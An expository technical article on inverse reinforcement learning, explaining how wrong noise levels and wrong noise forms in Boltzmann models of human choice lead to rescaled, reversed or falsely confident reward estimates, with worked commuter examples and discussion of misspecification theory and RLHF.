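# Wrong noise levels and noise forms in rewards inferred from suboptimal behavior

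## Inferring rewards from imperfect behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. It takes the behavior of a *demonstrator*, who may be a person or a simulated agent, and produces a *reward function*, which assigns numbers to states or actions according to how good they are for that demonstrator. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* introduced algorithms for the inverse problem when the observed behavior is optimal.

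The inverse problem matters because people often cannot write the reward down. Millions of people choose a route home every day, but nobody has a formula for how a good route trades traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Its reward function has 360 million parameters, was fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

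Travelers miss exits, misjudge traffic and follow routes out of habit. A program that infers rewards from their trips therefore needs a *noise model*, an assumption about how likely each choice is, including mistakes, under a given reward function. If the noise model is wrong, the program can infer the wrong reward and assign it far too much confidence.

### States, actions and values

A *state* is the demonstrator's situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the demonstrator can do there. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the roads around Pittsburgh this way in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions were 900,000 possible moves at intersections. The unknown reward function scored a segment by its road type, speed and number of lanes, and by the turn that led to it. A *policy* gives the probability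 of each action in each state. A driver who always turns left at a certain corner has a policy that gives "left" probability 1 there.

Immediate reward is a poor guide to choice, since a pleasant street may end in a traffic jam. IRL methods therefore usually work with *action values*, written Q. The value of action a in state s is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of whatever follows, on the assumption that the demonstrator acts as well as possible afterwards:

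Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, E is an average over possible next states, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *value gap* is the difference in value between two options.

Inferring rewards from actions is hard even when the demonstrator never errs, because many rewards explain the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal. If an agent keeps circling through three states, any one of them may be what attracts it. Ramachandran and Amir use this example in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) to argue that a learner should keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of committing to a single one. This ambiguity is a separate problem from noise, but each makes the other worse.

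### What one mistake does to a learner that expects none

If the demonstrator is perfect, every choice places a hard constraint on the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write this constraint as an inequality requiring the chosen option to have at least as much reward as every option the person passed over. Any reward that violates the inequality is ruled out.

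A commuter can drive to work by the river road or the highway, and prefers the river road. The commuter takes the river road on 99 mornings out of 100 but, half asleep, takes the highway on the other. If every choice is assumed to be optimal, the 99 trips imply that the river road is at least as good as the highway, and the one slip implies the reverse. Only rewards that make the two roads exactly equal fit all 100 trips, so the true reward is ruled out, and it stays ruled out however many more times the commuter takes the river road.

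People in the same observed state make different choices, which a model in which everyone picks the single best action cannot explain. Rawat and Rust call this general problem "statistical degeneracy". Ziebart and colleagues point out a similar problem with methods that look for a reward under which the demonstrated behavior beats all alternatives by a margin. When the behavior is imperfect, such a reward may not exist. Behavior is usually imperfect, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of robot operators with uneven skill and human raters whose judgments help to train language models.

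### The Boltzmann model

The usual remedy is to let the demonstrator err at random, with costly errors less likely than cheap ones. In the *Boltzmann model*, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all actions b available in s

The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfection. (Some authors write α for β, or divide by a "temperature", which is 1/β.) With two options, the odds of taking the better one are exp(β × value gap). For a value gap of 1, this gives:

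| β | Chance of the better option | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

The formula depends only on the product of β and the value gap, so interpreting a β of 5 requires knowing the units of the reward.

For a sequence of actions, the model multiplies the probabilities of the single choices:

P(demonstration | r) = P(a₁ | s₁) × P(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ)

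A demonstrator with β = 1 who faces three choices, each with a gap of 1, gets all three right about 39% of the time (0.731³). At β = 5 the figure is 98%. Multiplying the probabilities assumes, as Ramachandran and Amir state, that the policy stays the same over time and does not depend on earlier actions, so each choice is an independent draw.

Versions of the model differ in what they exponentiate. Ramachandran and Amir use the Q-values defined above, which are calculated as if every later action will be optimal. Other methods use "soft" values, which account for noise in later choices too. Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential to whole paths. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model of whole paths gives each route a probability of one third, while a model of single actions gives the separate route one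 half and the other two a quarter each, only because those two start on the same road.

### From choices to a posterior

A learner can use a noise model to infer the reward from behavior. The *likelihood* of a reward is the probability that the noise model assigns to the observed behavior if that reward is the true one. Maximum likelihood picks the reward with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian learner starts from a *prior*, the probability of each reward before any observation. It multiplies each reward's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to 1 to get the *posterior*.

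Suppose the river road is worth either 1 more or 1 less to the commuter than the highway. The learner assumes β = 1 and sees the commuter take the river road on two mornings and the highway on a third. The likelihood of these choices is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.144, if the commuter prefers the river road, and 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731, or 0.053, if the commuter prefers the highway. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the reward that favors the river road. With equal priors, the posterior probability of that reward is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.053), or about 73%. With a prior of 20%, it would be about 40%. Because the model allows for noise, the highway morning lowers the probability of the true reward without reducing it to zero.

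If the value gap can be any number, the maximum likelihood estimate is the gap at which the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. The commuter took the river road two times out of three, so exp(β × gap) must equal 2, and at β = 1 the estimated gap is 0.69.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner that wants to minimize its expected loss over the posterior should follow the policy that is optimal for the posterior's mean reward. Misplaced confidence in a reward therefore directly affects the learner's behavior.

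### Where the model came from

The Boltzmann formula is older than IRL. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. The Boltzmann model has this property because its odds depend only on the values of the two options. Luce's derivation requires choice data from every possible set of options. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that most experiments and surveys cannot supply this data.

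Economists derived the same Boltzmann formula by assuming that people make no mistakes. In their models, each option carries a random bonus that the chooser can see and the observer cannot, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities match the Boltzmann formula exactly. Rawat and Rust explain that this distribution is popular because it yields simple formulas, whereas normally distributed bonuses, another natural choice, require heavy computation. They also note that Bayesian IRL treats a surprising choice as an error, while the economic model treats it as a good decision made for reasons the observer cannot see.

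Ramachandran and Amir brought the formula into IRL in 2007 because it makes better actions more likely and "is easy to reason with". They tested it on simulated agents that were not quite optimal, including one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead, and recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. That agent's errors came from its limited planning and not from chance, so the noise model was wrong, but it still gave better results than using no noise model. The test was mild, however, because the agent's planning horizon was only slightly too short.

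A year later Ziebart and colleagues tested their path version on the trips of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They fitted it to a fifth of the usable trips, fewer than 2,000, and held back the other 7,403 for testing. On the test trips, the path model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's real one for 78.8% of the distance. The action-level Boltzmann model reached 77.3%, a margin method 75.3% and a fastest-route rule 72.4%. These figures measure how well each model predicts routes. They can't be used to check whether the inferred rewards were right, because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards.

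Ziebart and colleagues justified their formula by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows, because any other adds information one does not have. Jeon and colleagues applied this argument directly to human error. They describe a person who does well enough, but whose average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice produce the same shortfall. The one with the highest entropy is the Boltzmann distribution, with exactly one value of β for each ε and a smaller β for a larger shortfall.

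To illustrate the argument, suppose a person chooses among three options worth 0, 1 and 2, and earns 1.5 on average. They might take the best option half the time and the middle one otherwise (entropy 0.69), or the best option 75% of the time and the worst one otherwise (entropy 0.56). The Boltzmann distribution with the same average has β of about 0.83 and puts 62% on the best option, 27% on the middle one and 12% on the worst. Its entropy is 0.90, higher than that of the other two distributions.

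This is a good reason to use the formula when we know only the average shortfall, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. The person who picks the worst option 25% of the time fits the average just as well and makes the big mistake twice as often as the Boltzmann model predicts. The argument also doesn't determine the size of ε, and hence of β.

In practice, researchers often choose β out of habit. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work tended either to leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or to fix it at some other value by rule of thumb. The formula is also still the default, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as "the standard Boltzmann rationality model". The Bayesian method doesn't require this formula, since a different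 model of the demonstrator just supplies a different likelihood, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes.

### Three ways to get the noise wrong

The mildest error is a wrong noise level. The demonstrator chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but the learner assumes a coefficient β̂ that differs from the true β. The learner's confidence can depend heavily on β̂. For example, after the commuter's three mornings, it is 73% at β̂ = 1 and 99.3% at β̂ = 5.

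A *systematic error* is a mistake that recurs in the same direction in similar situations. For example, the commuter might wrongly believe that the river road is closed and so take the highway every day. The Boltzmann model treats each trip as an independent draw, so every trip adds to the evidence that the commuter prefers highways. The problem here is more than a badly chosen β. If the learner considers only Boltzmann choosers who know which roads are open, its model is *misspecified*, meaning that none of the explanations it considers is the process that produced the data. Ghosal and colleagues test the two cases separately, first with simulated people who are Boltzmann choosers of unknown β and then with simulated people who have built-in biases.

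The remaining error is in the tails of the noise, or how fast the probability of a mistake falls as the value lost increases. Boltzmann noise is *light-tailed*, which means that large mistakes are extremely rare. At β = 1, a person choosing between two options with a value gap of 10 should pick the worse one about once in 22,000 tries. Real people sometimes press the wrong button, and the chance of doing so may have little to do with how much value they lose. A mistake whose probability does not depend on the value lost is a *lapse*. Under *heavy-tailed* noise, large mistakes are uncommon but not extremely rare, and one of them is weak evidence about what the person wants. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a single mistake across a gap of 10 can cancel ten correct choices across a gap of 1.

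## What theory says about a wrong noise level

If a demonstrator chooses by the Boltzmann formula and the learner has everything right except β, then with unlimited data the learner infers a reward of the wrong scale that still ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as part of a general theory of how wrong a noise model can be before it leads to a wrong reward. The guarantee fails when something else fixes the scale of the reward or when β varies from choice to choice, and it does not cover a learner with little data.

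### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate treat a noise model, which they call a behavioral model, as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Let g be the function that really produces the demonstrator's behavior and f the one that the learner assumes. If the true reward is r*, the learner observes the policy g(r*). Given unlimited data, it settles on a reward r̂ under which its own model predicts exactly that policy:

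f(r̂) = g(r*)

When f and g differ, r̂ will usually differ from r*. Whether this does any harm depends on how close the two rewards need to be, and Skalse and Abate use two standards. The looser one requires the rewards to have the same optimal policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters in practice because a program often cannot find the optimal policy and has to choose between imperfect ones.

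The model f is *robust* to g if every r̂ that solves the equation is equivalent to r*. The definition also requires that f lead to an equivalent reward when f is the correct model, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can produce, because otherwise the equation may have no solution.

Skalse and Abate proved that, by the stricter standard, a Boltzmann model with one coefficient β is robust to a demonstrator with any other β. The demonstrator's β can depend on the reward function, as it would for someone who takes more care when more is at stake overall, but it must be the same in every state. They proved the same for the version of the model that uses soft values. By this standard, a wrong β is the only error in the noise model that the Boltzmann model is robust to.

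### Why the error only rescales the reward

Since only the product of β and the action values affects choices, a change in one can make up for a change in the other:

β · Q(s, a) = β̂ · [ (β/β̂) · Q(s, a) ]

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies all action values by the same number. A demonstrator with reward r and coefficient β therefore behaves exactly like one with reward (β/β̂) · r and coefficient β̂. A learner that assumes β̂ infers the rescaled reward.

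The commuter from the previous section has a true value gap of 1 in favor of the river road and a true β of 1, and so takes the river road on 73.1% of mornings. From this frequency, a learner that assumes β̂ = 5 infers a gap of 0.2, and a learner that assumes β̂ = 0.4 infers a gap of 2.5. Both infer that the commuter prefers the river road. In a larger problem, the rescaling multiplies the total reward of every policy by the same factor, so the ranking of policies does not change.

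To show that no other error is harmless, Skalse and Abate worked out every change to a reward that preserves the ranking of policies. Each consists of one or more of the following: rescaling; *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving; and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Of these, only rescaling affects a Boltzmann demonstrator's choices, and it has the same effect as changing β.

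The same fact means that choices alone cannot reveal β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which studies how to infer rewards from the behavior of competing players, notes that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game looks the same as an erratic player in a high-stakes game. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, adds that none of the axiom systems used to derive the Boltzmann formula determines β.

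### When something else fixes the scale

Often the learner already knows part of the reward, and this fixes the scale. Suppose that a person decides, again and again, whether to do a job that costs 1 in effort. The learner knows the cost but not what the job is worth to the person. The true worth is 3 and the true β is 1, so the net gain is 2 and the person does the job 88% of the time. To match that frequency, the learner must choose a worth w for which

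β̂ · (w − 1) = 1 · (3 − 1) = 2

| Assumed β̂ | Inferred worth | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | wrongly prefers this job to one worth 4 |
| 1 | 3 | correct |
| 4 | 1.5 | wrongly prefers a job worth 2 to this one |

The other jobs in the table also cost 1, and the learner knows their worth. More data does not help because each inferred worth already reproduces the observed frequency exactly.

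If a learner with β̂ = 4 could rescale everything, it would put the cost at 0.25, the job's worth at 0.75 and the rival job's worth at 0.5, and it would still rank the jobs correctly. But the cost and the rival job's worth are fixed, so the whole error falls on the job's worth, the only number the learner can change. Direct choices between the two jobs would have revealed the right order, because a wrong β̂ changes the size of an inferred gap but not its sign.

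Skalse and Abate note that their results hold under most restrictions on the candidate rewards, such as the common requirement that a reward be a weighted sum of known features. But if a restriction fixes the scale, the rescaled reward is no longer a candidate. The learner's model may then be unable to reproduce the observed policy, so the theorem's conditions are not met.

Ghosal and colleagues used a restriction of this kind in their simulations. Each candidate reward consists of four numbers, one for each color of grid cell, whose squares must add up to 1. This is a natural way to remove the ambiguity of scale, but it means that rescaling the reward can't compensate for a wrong β̂, so the error can only change the relative sizes of the numbers.

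In a smaller example, a learner that assumes the wrong β reverses a driver's priorities, even with unlimited data. Suppose that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of scenery and speed, that the squares of the weights must add up to 1, that the true weights are 0.8 for scenery and 0.6 for speed, and that β is 1. In nine tenths of the driver's choices, the two roads differ only by one unit of scenery, and the driver takes the more scenic road 69% of the time. In the remaining tenth, they differ only by one unit of speed, and the driver takes the faster road 65% of the time. If the learner assumes β̂ = 4, a scenery weight of only 0.2 explains the 69%, but the speed weight then has to be about 0.98. With unlimited data, the best fit is a scenery weight of 0.21 and a speed weight of 0.98.

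Underestimating β can do the same. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the learner assumes β̂ = 0.25, the weights that best fit the same mix of choices are 0.97 and 0.22.

A limit on the size of the reward is a milder restriction. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that chooses the environments in which it watches an expert. The main theorems assume that the learner knows β. An appendix drops this assumption and gives the same rescaling as above, provided that the rescaled reward stays within the learner's size limit. The limit can rule out the rescaled reward only when the learner underestimates β, because the reward must then be larger to compensate. For example, if the limit is 1 and the true weights have length 0.8, a learner that assumes half the true β would need weights of length 1.6, which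 exceeds the limit, while a learner that assumes twice the true β would need a length of only 0.4.

### When the size of the reward matters for acting

Even a learner that is free to rescale can go wrong afterwards, if it weighs the inferred reward against something else.

In the setting of Villin and colleagues, the learner does not simply maximize the inferred reward. It follows a Boltzmann policy of its own, and the measure of success adds a bonus for randomness whose weight is set by β̂. A reward of the wrong size then makes the learner too random or not random enough. In effect it copies the demonstrator's level of noise, where its own objective calls for a different one. The resulting loss is at most

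(β/β̂ − 1)² × a constant that depends on the reward and the environments

The squared term is 0.01 for a 10% mismatch and 0.25 for a 50% mismatch, so a mismatch five times as large allows 25 times the loss. The accompanying guarantee for the learner holds only if the rescaled reward is close enough to the true one. No number of demonstrations removes the loss, as the authors note. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, because a learner that used the same reward only to rank policies by their total reward would lose nothing.

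The same issue arises in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) for language models. Developers infer a reward from people's comparisons of a model's answers, then train the model to earn that reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Pitis shows that the outcome depends only on the ratio of the reward's scale to the penalty's weight. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, the better one is worth 1 more, and the penalty has weight 1. The trained model then gives the better answer 73% of the time. If the developers assume half the true β, they infer a reward difference of 2, and the model gives the better answer 88% of the time. Doubling the penalty weight restores the 73%. The error is therefore harmless if the developers tune the penalty weight by looking at results, but not if they reuse a weight from another project.

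### When one β̂ covers several noise levels

The theorem requires the demonstrator's β to be the same in every state. People are more careful in some situations than in others, and this variation can reverse a ranking even when nothing fixes the reward's scale.

Suppose road A is worth 5 more than road C, and road B is worth 1 more than C. The commuter is distracted when choosing between A and C (β = 0.2) and fully attentive when choosing between B and C (β = 2). A learner assumes β̂ = 1 for both choices.

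| Choice | True gap | True β | Chance of the better road | Gap inferred at β̂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 5 | 0.2 | 73% | 1 |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |

The learner ranks B above A, although A is better by 4. It still gets each observed choice right, since it prefers both A and B to C. But it goes wrong when it compares across the two situations. If it has to give up either A in the first situation or B in the second, it gives up A, which loses 5 and saves 1.

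No single value of β̂ corrects this, because changing β̂ multiplies both inferred gaps by the same factor. The learner needs the ratio between the two noise levels. With β̂ = 0.1 for the distracted choices and β̂ = 1 for the attentive ones, both coefficients are half their true values. The inferred gaps are then 10 and 2, which are twice the true gaps but in the right proportion.

Ghosal and colleagues point out that researchers usually pool all types of feedback under one β, although comparing two finished routes may be much easier than demonstrating a good one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes the same criticism of the standard way to learn from comparisons, which uses one fixed β for every answer. The paper proposes varying β with the expected reliability of each comparison, so that less reliable judgments have less influence on the reward. If the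 estimates of relative reliability are wrong, the method can itself create distortions of the kind shown in the table.

### When data are few

Skalse and Abate analyze the limit of infinite data and leave finite data to later work. A wrong β̂ has a different effect when data is finite, because β̂ determines how much the learner concludes from each choice.

Suppose the reward for option X is either 1 more or 1 less than the reward for option Y, and the learner starts by treating these two possibilities as equally likely. The person picks the better option 60% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4. Over ten choices, there is about a one in six chance that the person will pick the worse option more often than the better one.

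Each choice of X multiplies the odds in favor of X by exp(β̂), and each choice of Y divides them by the same factor. After a split of 6 to 4, the odds in favor of the leading option are therefore exp(2β̂). At β̂ = 0.4 this gives a probability of 69%, which is correct because, among people like this one, the option that leads 6 to 4 is the better one 69% of the time. At β̂ = 5 the learner assigns a probability of 99.995%, which implies an error about once in 22,000 such cases, but the leading option is actually the worse one in nearly a third of them.

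Both learners have the same favorite, so the harm depends on how they use their confidence. Suppose that acting on the favorite gains 1 if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong, while asking the person again has almost no penalty. The learner with β̂ = 0.4 is 69% confident, so it should ask, because acting would lose 0.86 on average. The learner with β̂ = 5 is almost certain, so it acts. Prior knowledge can also make the favorites differ. If the option that leads 6 to 4 had a prior probability of 10%, its posterior probability would be 20% at β̂ = 0.4 and 99.96% at β̂ = 5.

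Assuming too low a β is also a problem, because the learner gives each choice too little weight. After 100 choices that split 60 to 40, the probability of the leading option should be 99.97%, but a learner with β̂ = 0.05 assigns it only 73% and continues to query.

### Is it safer to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who lack a good estimate of β to guess too low rather than too high. They base this advice on simulations in which overestimates did more damage than underestimates, and on three propositions meant to explain that pattern, only one of which holds as stated.

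**A low β̂ can mislead the learner even if the person is optimal.** Suppose that the gap in reward between two options is either 0.01 or 10, and that a perfect chooser picks the better one. At β̂ = 1, this choice has probability 50.2% if the gap is 0.01 and 99.995% if it is 10, so the learner favors the gap of 10 even when the true gap is 0.01. This contradicts the proposition that, if the person is optimal, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate for every β̂. The proof replaces the probability of the observed choice with exp(β̂ × the choice's reward), which leaves out the sum over all options by which the Boltzmann formula divides. That sum depends on the reward, so it cannot be dropped when comparing rewards. The proposition holds at β̂ = 0, where all rewards are equally likely, and in the limit of very large β̂ if the chosen option is the unique best one.

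In that example the learner at least prefers the right option. With several features it may not. Take a driver who never errs and whose true weights are 0.6 on scenery and 0.8 on speed. In 90 choices the roads differ only by one unit of scenery, and the driver always takes the more scenic one. In ten others, one road has an extra unit of speed and the other an extra unit of scenery, and the driver always takes the faster one. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, a learner with β̂ = 1 infers weights of about 0.94 and 0.33, which imply that all ten of those trade-offs were mistakes. At β̂ = 1, even the largest possible scenery weight gives the scenic choice a probability of only 73%, so raising that weight improves the fit to the 90 choices more than it worsens the fit to the other ten. At β̂ = 20 the learner infers about 0.48 and 0.88, which is the right order, so for this driver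 the harm comes from setting β̂ too low.

**The learner tends to become more confident as β̂ increases.** Ghosal and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the posterior, where low entropy means high confidence. Their proof covers only the two extremes. At β̂ = 0 the learner ignores the data and keeps its prior, and as β̂ grows without limit it rules out every reward under which the observed choice was not the best. The proof doesn't show that confidence rises steadily in between, and it can fall. For example, suppose that the reward gap in favor of the first option is 10, 0.01 or −10, with equal prior probabilities, and that the person picks the first option once. At β̂ = 1 the learner gives the gap of 10 a probability of about two thirds and the gap of 0.01 about one third, but as β̂ grows without limit both probabilities approach one half, so the learner becomes less confident.

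| β̂ | Gap of 10 | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of −10 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 66.6% | 33.4% | 0.003% | 0.64 |
| infinite | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |

The learner is more confident at β̂ = 1 than in the limit as β̂ grows without bound. At moderate β̂, a large gap explains the choice better than a tiny one, but in the limit both explain it perfectly, so the learner cannot tell them apart. When the candidates are instead equal and opposite gaps, as in the example with ten choices, confidence in the leading option rises steadily with β̂.

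If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward stays below a ceiling that falls exponentially as β̂ increases. The sum in the Boltzmann formula includes the best option, so the probability of the observed choice is at most exp(−β̂ × loss), where the loss is how much worse the choice was than the best option. For a loss of 1, the ceiling is 37% at β̂ = 1 and 0.7% at β̂ = 5. The likelihood itself may rise before it falls. For example, if the second best of ten options is only slightly worse than the best, a person is more likely to pick it at a moderate β̂ than at zero.

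A low likelihood for the true reward is harmful only if other rewards have higher likelihoods, and some do. If there are n options, any reward under which the observed choice was the best gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n. With equal priors, the odds of the true reward against such a reward are therefore at most n × exp(−β̂ × loss), so a large enough β̂ makes them arbitrarily small after a single mistake.

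A low β̂ has no comparable effect when data are few. With two options, one observed choice can change the log odds between two candidate rewards by at most β̂ times the difference between their reward gaps. A learner with a small β̂ therefore stays close to its prior after ten choices, whatever they were, so at worst it learns too little. This supports guessing a low β̂ when the learner has seen few choices from an error-prone person and can still ask for more.

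Guessing low protects the learner less as data accumulate, because many small changes can add up to a confident mistake. With unlimited data, guessing low has no general advantage. In the example of the job with a known cost, the learner with β̂ = 0.5 was wrong about a rival worth 4, and the learner with β̂ = 4 was wrong about a rival worth 2.

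## What theory says about a wrong noise form and false confidence

A wrong β on its own need not change which options a learner prefers. But if the noise formula is wrong, the learner can prefer the wrong option and become more certain of it with more data. This is because it converges on the candidate reward that best predicts the behavior, even if that reward is false.

### The closest candidate

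Suppose the commuter prefers the river road by 1 and has a β of 1. On a random half of mornings, a faulty app reports that the river road is closed, and the commuter takes the highway. On the other mornings the commuter takes the river road 73.1% of the time, which makes 36.6% of all mornings. The learner does not know about the app. It assumes a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 who knows that both roads are open, and it considers only two possible rewards, in which the river road is worth either 1 more or 1 less than the highway.

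Neither reward predicts a share of 36.6%. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far a prediction q is from the real frequencies p:

D(p, q) = Σ p(a) · log[ p(a) / q(a) ], where the sum runs over all actions a

It is zero if the prediction matches the frequencies exactly and positive otherwise. When the data cover several situations, each one counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

| Candidate reward | Predicted share of river road | Divergence from the real share |
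|---|---|---|
| River road worth 1 more (true) | 73.1% | 0.291 |
| Highway worth 1 more (false) | 26.9% | 0.022 |

Lecture notes from Stanford give a short derivation of why the divergence determines which candidate is selected. As data accumulate, the average log likelihood per trip approaches Σ p log q, which equals Σ p log p minus the divergence. Σ p log p is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest likelihood has the smallest divergence. That candidate is the *best-fitting wrong reward*, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter.

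The log odds move toward the false reward by an average of 0.269 per trip, which is the difference between the two divergences. After 20 trips the learner is typically 99.5% sure that the commuter prefers the highway, and after 50 trips the odds are typically about 700,000 to 1.

Adding more candidates does not help here. If the value gap can be any number, the learner infers that the highway is worth 0.55 more, which reproduces the 36.6% exactly. The divergence is then zero, so comparing predicted and observed road choices cannot reveal the error. Economists call this *econometric* misspecification, in which the model can match the data but its parameter is not the quantity of interest. They distinguish it from *statistical* misspecification, in which the model cannot match the data.

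Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified models in IRL, describe a harder case: Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health effects or expects to relapse. A reward for smoking predicts his behavior across many hypothetical situations, but he may not value smoking at all. They conclude that standard IRL would miss his true values even with unlimited data from such situations.

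The best-fitting reward also depends on which situations the learner observes. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of a buyer who likes cold drinks on warm days, observed by a learner that has no record of the temperature. Suppose the buyer prefers cold drinks by 2 on warm days and hot drinks by 2 on cold days, again with β = 1. If 80% of the purchases come from warm days, the learner infers a general preference for cold drinks of about 1. If 80% come from cold days, it infers a preference for hot drinks of the same size.

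### Why the posterior narrows anyway

A Bayesian posterior compares the candidates only with one another. If every candidate fits badly but one fits slightly better than the others, its probability rises relative to theirs with almost every new batch of data. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of best-fitting candidates. This set depends on the model, the prior's range and the real distribution of the data.

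For the commuter with the faulty app, a learner that allows any value gap and starts with a flat prior would typically report these 95% intervals:

| Trips observed | Inferred advantage of the highway |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 to 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 to 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 to 0.59 |

The true advantage is −1. The interval shrinks around the wrong value at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trips. Its width measures how precisely the learner has estimated the best-fitting reward, but not how far that reward is from the true one.

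Halbert White made the same point about maximum likelihood in 1982. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) quote his warning that the estimator has a well-defined limit but "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". They ask when the posterior of a Bayesian who takes misspecification seriously would still concentrate on the pseudo-true value. In their setting, this requires a prior under which misspecification is negligible, and the result fails under small changes to that prior.

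The interval can have the wrong width even when it is read as an interval for the best-fitting reward. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that under regularity conditions the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the maximum likelihood estimate, but its spread generally differs from the estimate's real variability. Their example is a learner that estimates an average and assumes that the data have variance 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, its 95% interval contains the true average only 49% of the time. If the real standard deviation is one half, the interval almost always contains the true average and is twice as wide as necessary. The best-fitting average in this example is the true one, so only the interval's width is wrong.

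### Certainty by chance

When two wrong candidates fit equally well, the learner usually becomes nearly certain of one of them, and chance determines which.

Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, illustrates this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two chances of heads, 45% and 55%. A Boltzmann learner with β̂ = 1 predicts these choice probabilities for value gaps of −0.2 and 0.2. The drink buyer behaves like the coin if warm and cold days are equally common and come in random order, because half of the purchases are then cold drinks.

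Each purchase multiplies or divides the odds by 0.55/0.45, so the odds depend only on how many more times one drink has been bought than the other. A lead of 24 purchases gives a probability above 99%, whether the buyer has made 100 purchases or a million. The typical lead grows with the square root of the number of purchases, so a lead of 24 eventually becomes normal.

| Purchases | Chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one candidate |
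|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% |

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved a general version of this result. For two distinct models that are equally wrong, the posterior probability of the first approaches either 0 or 1, each with probability one half. As more data are added to the same data set, this probability can keep swinging between the two extremes.

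An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but Huggins and Miller note that near-ties behave the same way until the data set is large enough to separate the candidates. Biologists have encountered this problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees. In IRL, two halves of a data set might therefore each support a different reward with near certainty.

Huggins and Miller propose drawing many new data sets at random from the original one, computing a posterior for each, and averaging them. If the resampled data sets are as large as the original, the probability given to one of two tied models still varies from one original data set to the next, but can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they are much smaller than the original but still grow with it, the probability approaches one half. Averaging shows the learner's uncertainty between the models, but it does not add the true model to the candidates.

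### Noise forms that do no harm

Not every wrong noise form leads to a wrong preference. Skalse and Abate proved exactly which ones a Boltzmann learner can tolerate by the looser of their two standards, under which the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one. The demonstrator's real behavior must meet two conditions in every state and for every possible reward function:

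- every action has some probability above zero
- the most likely actions are exactly the best ones, meaning those with the highest action value

The second condition matters most, because a Boltzmann learner always treats the most frequent action as the best and is therefore right whenever that is true. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without the first condition, because such algorithms would treat an action that never occurs as very unlikely.

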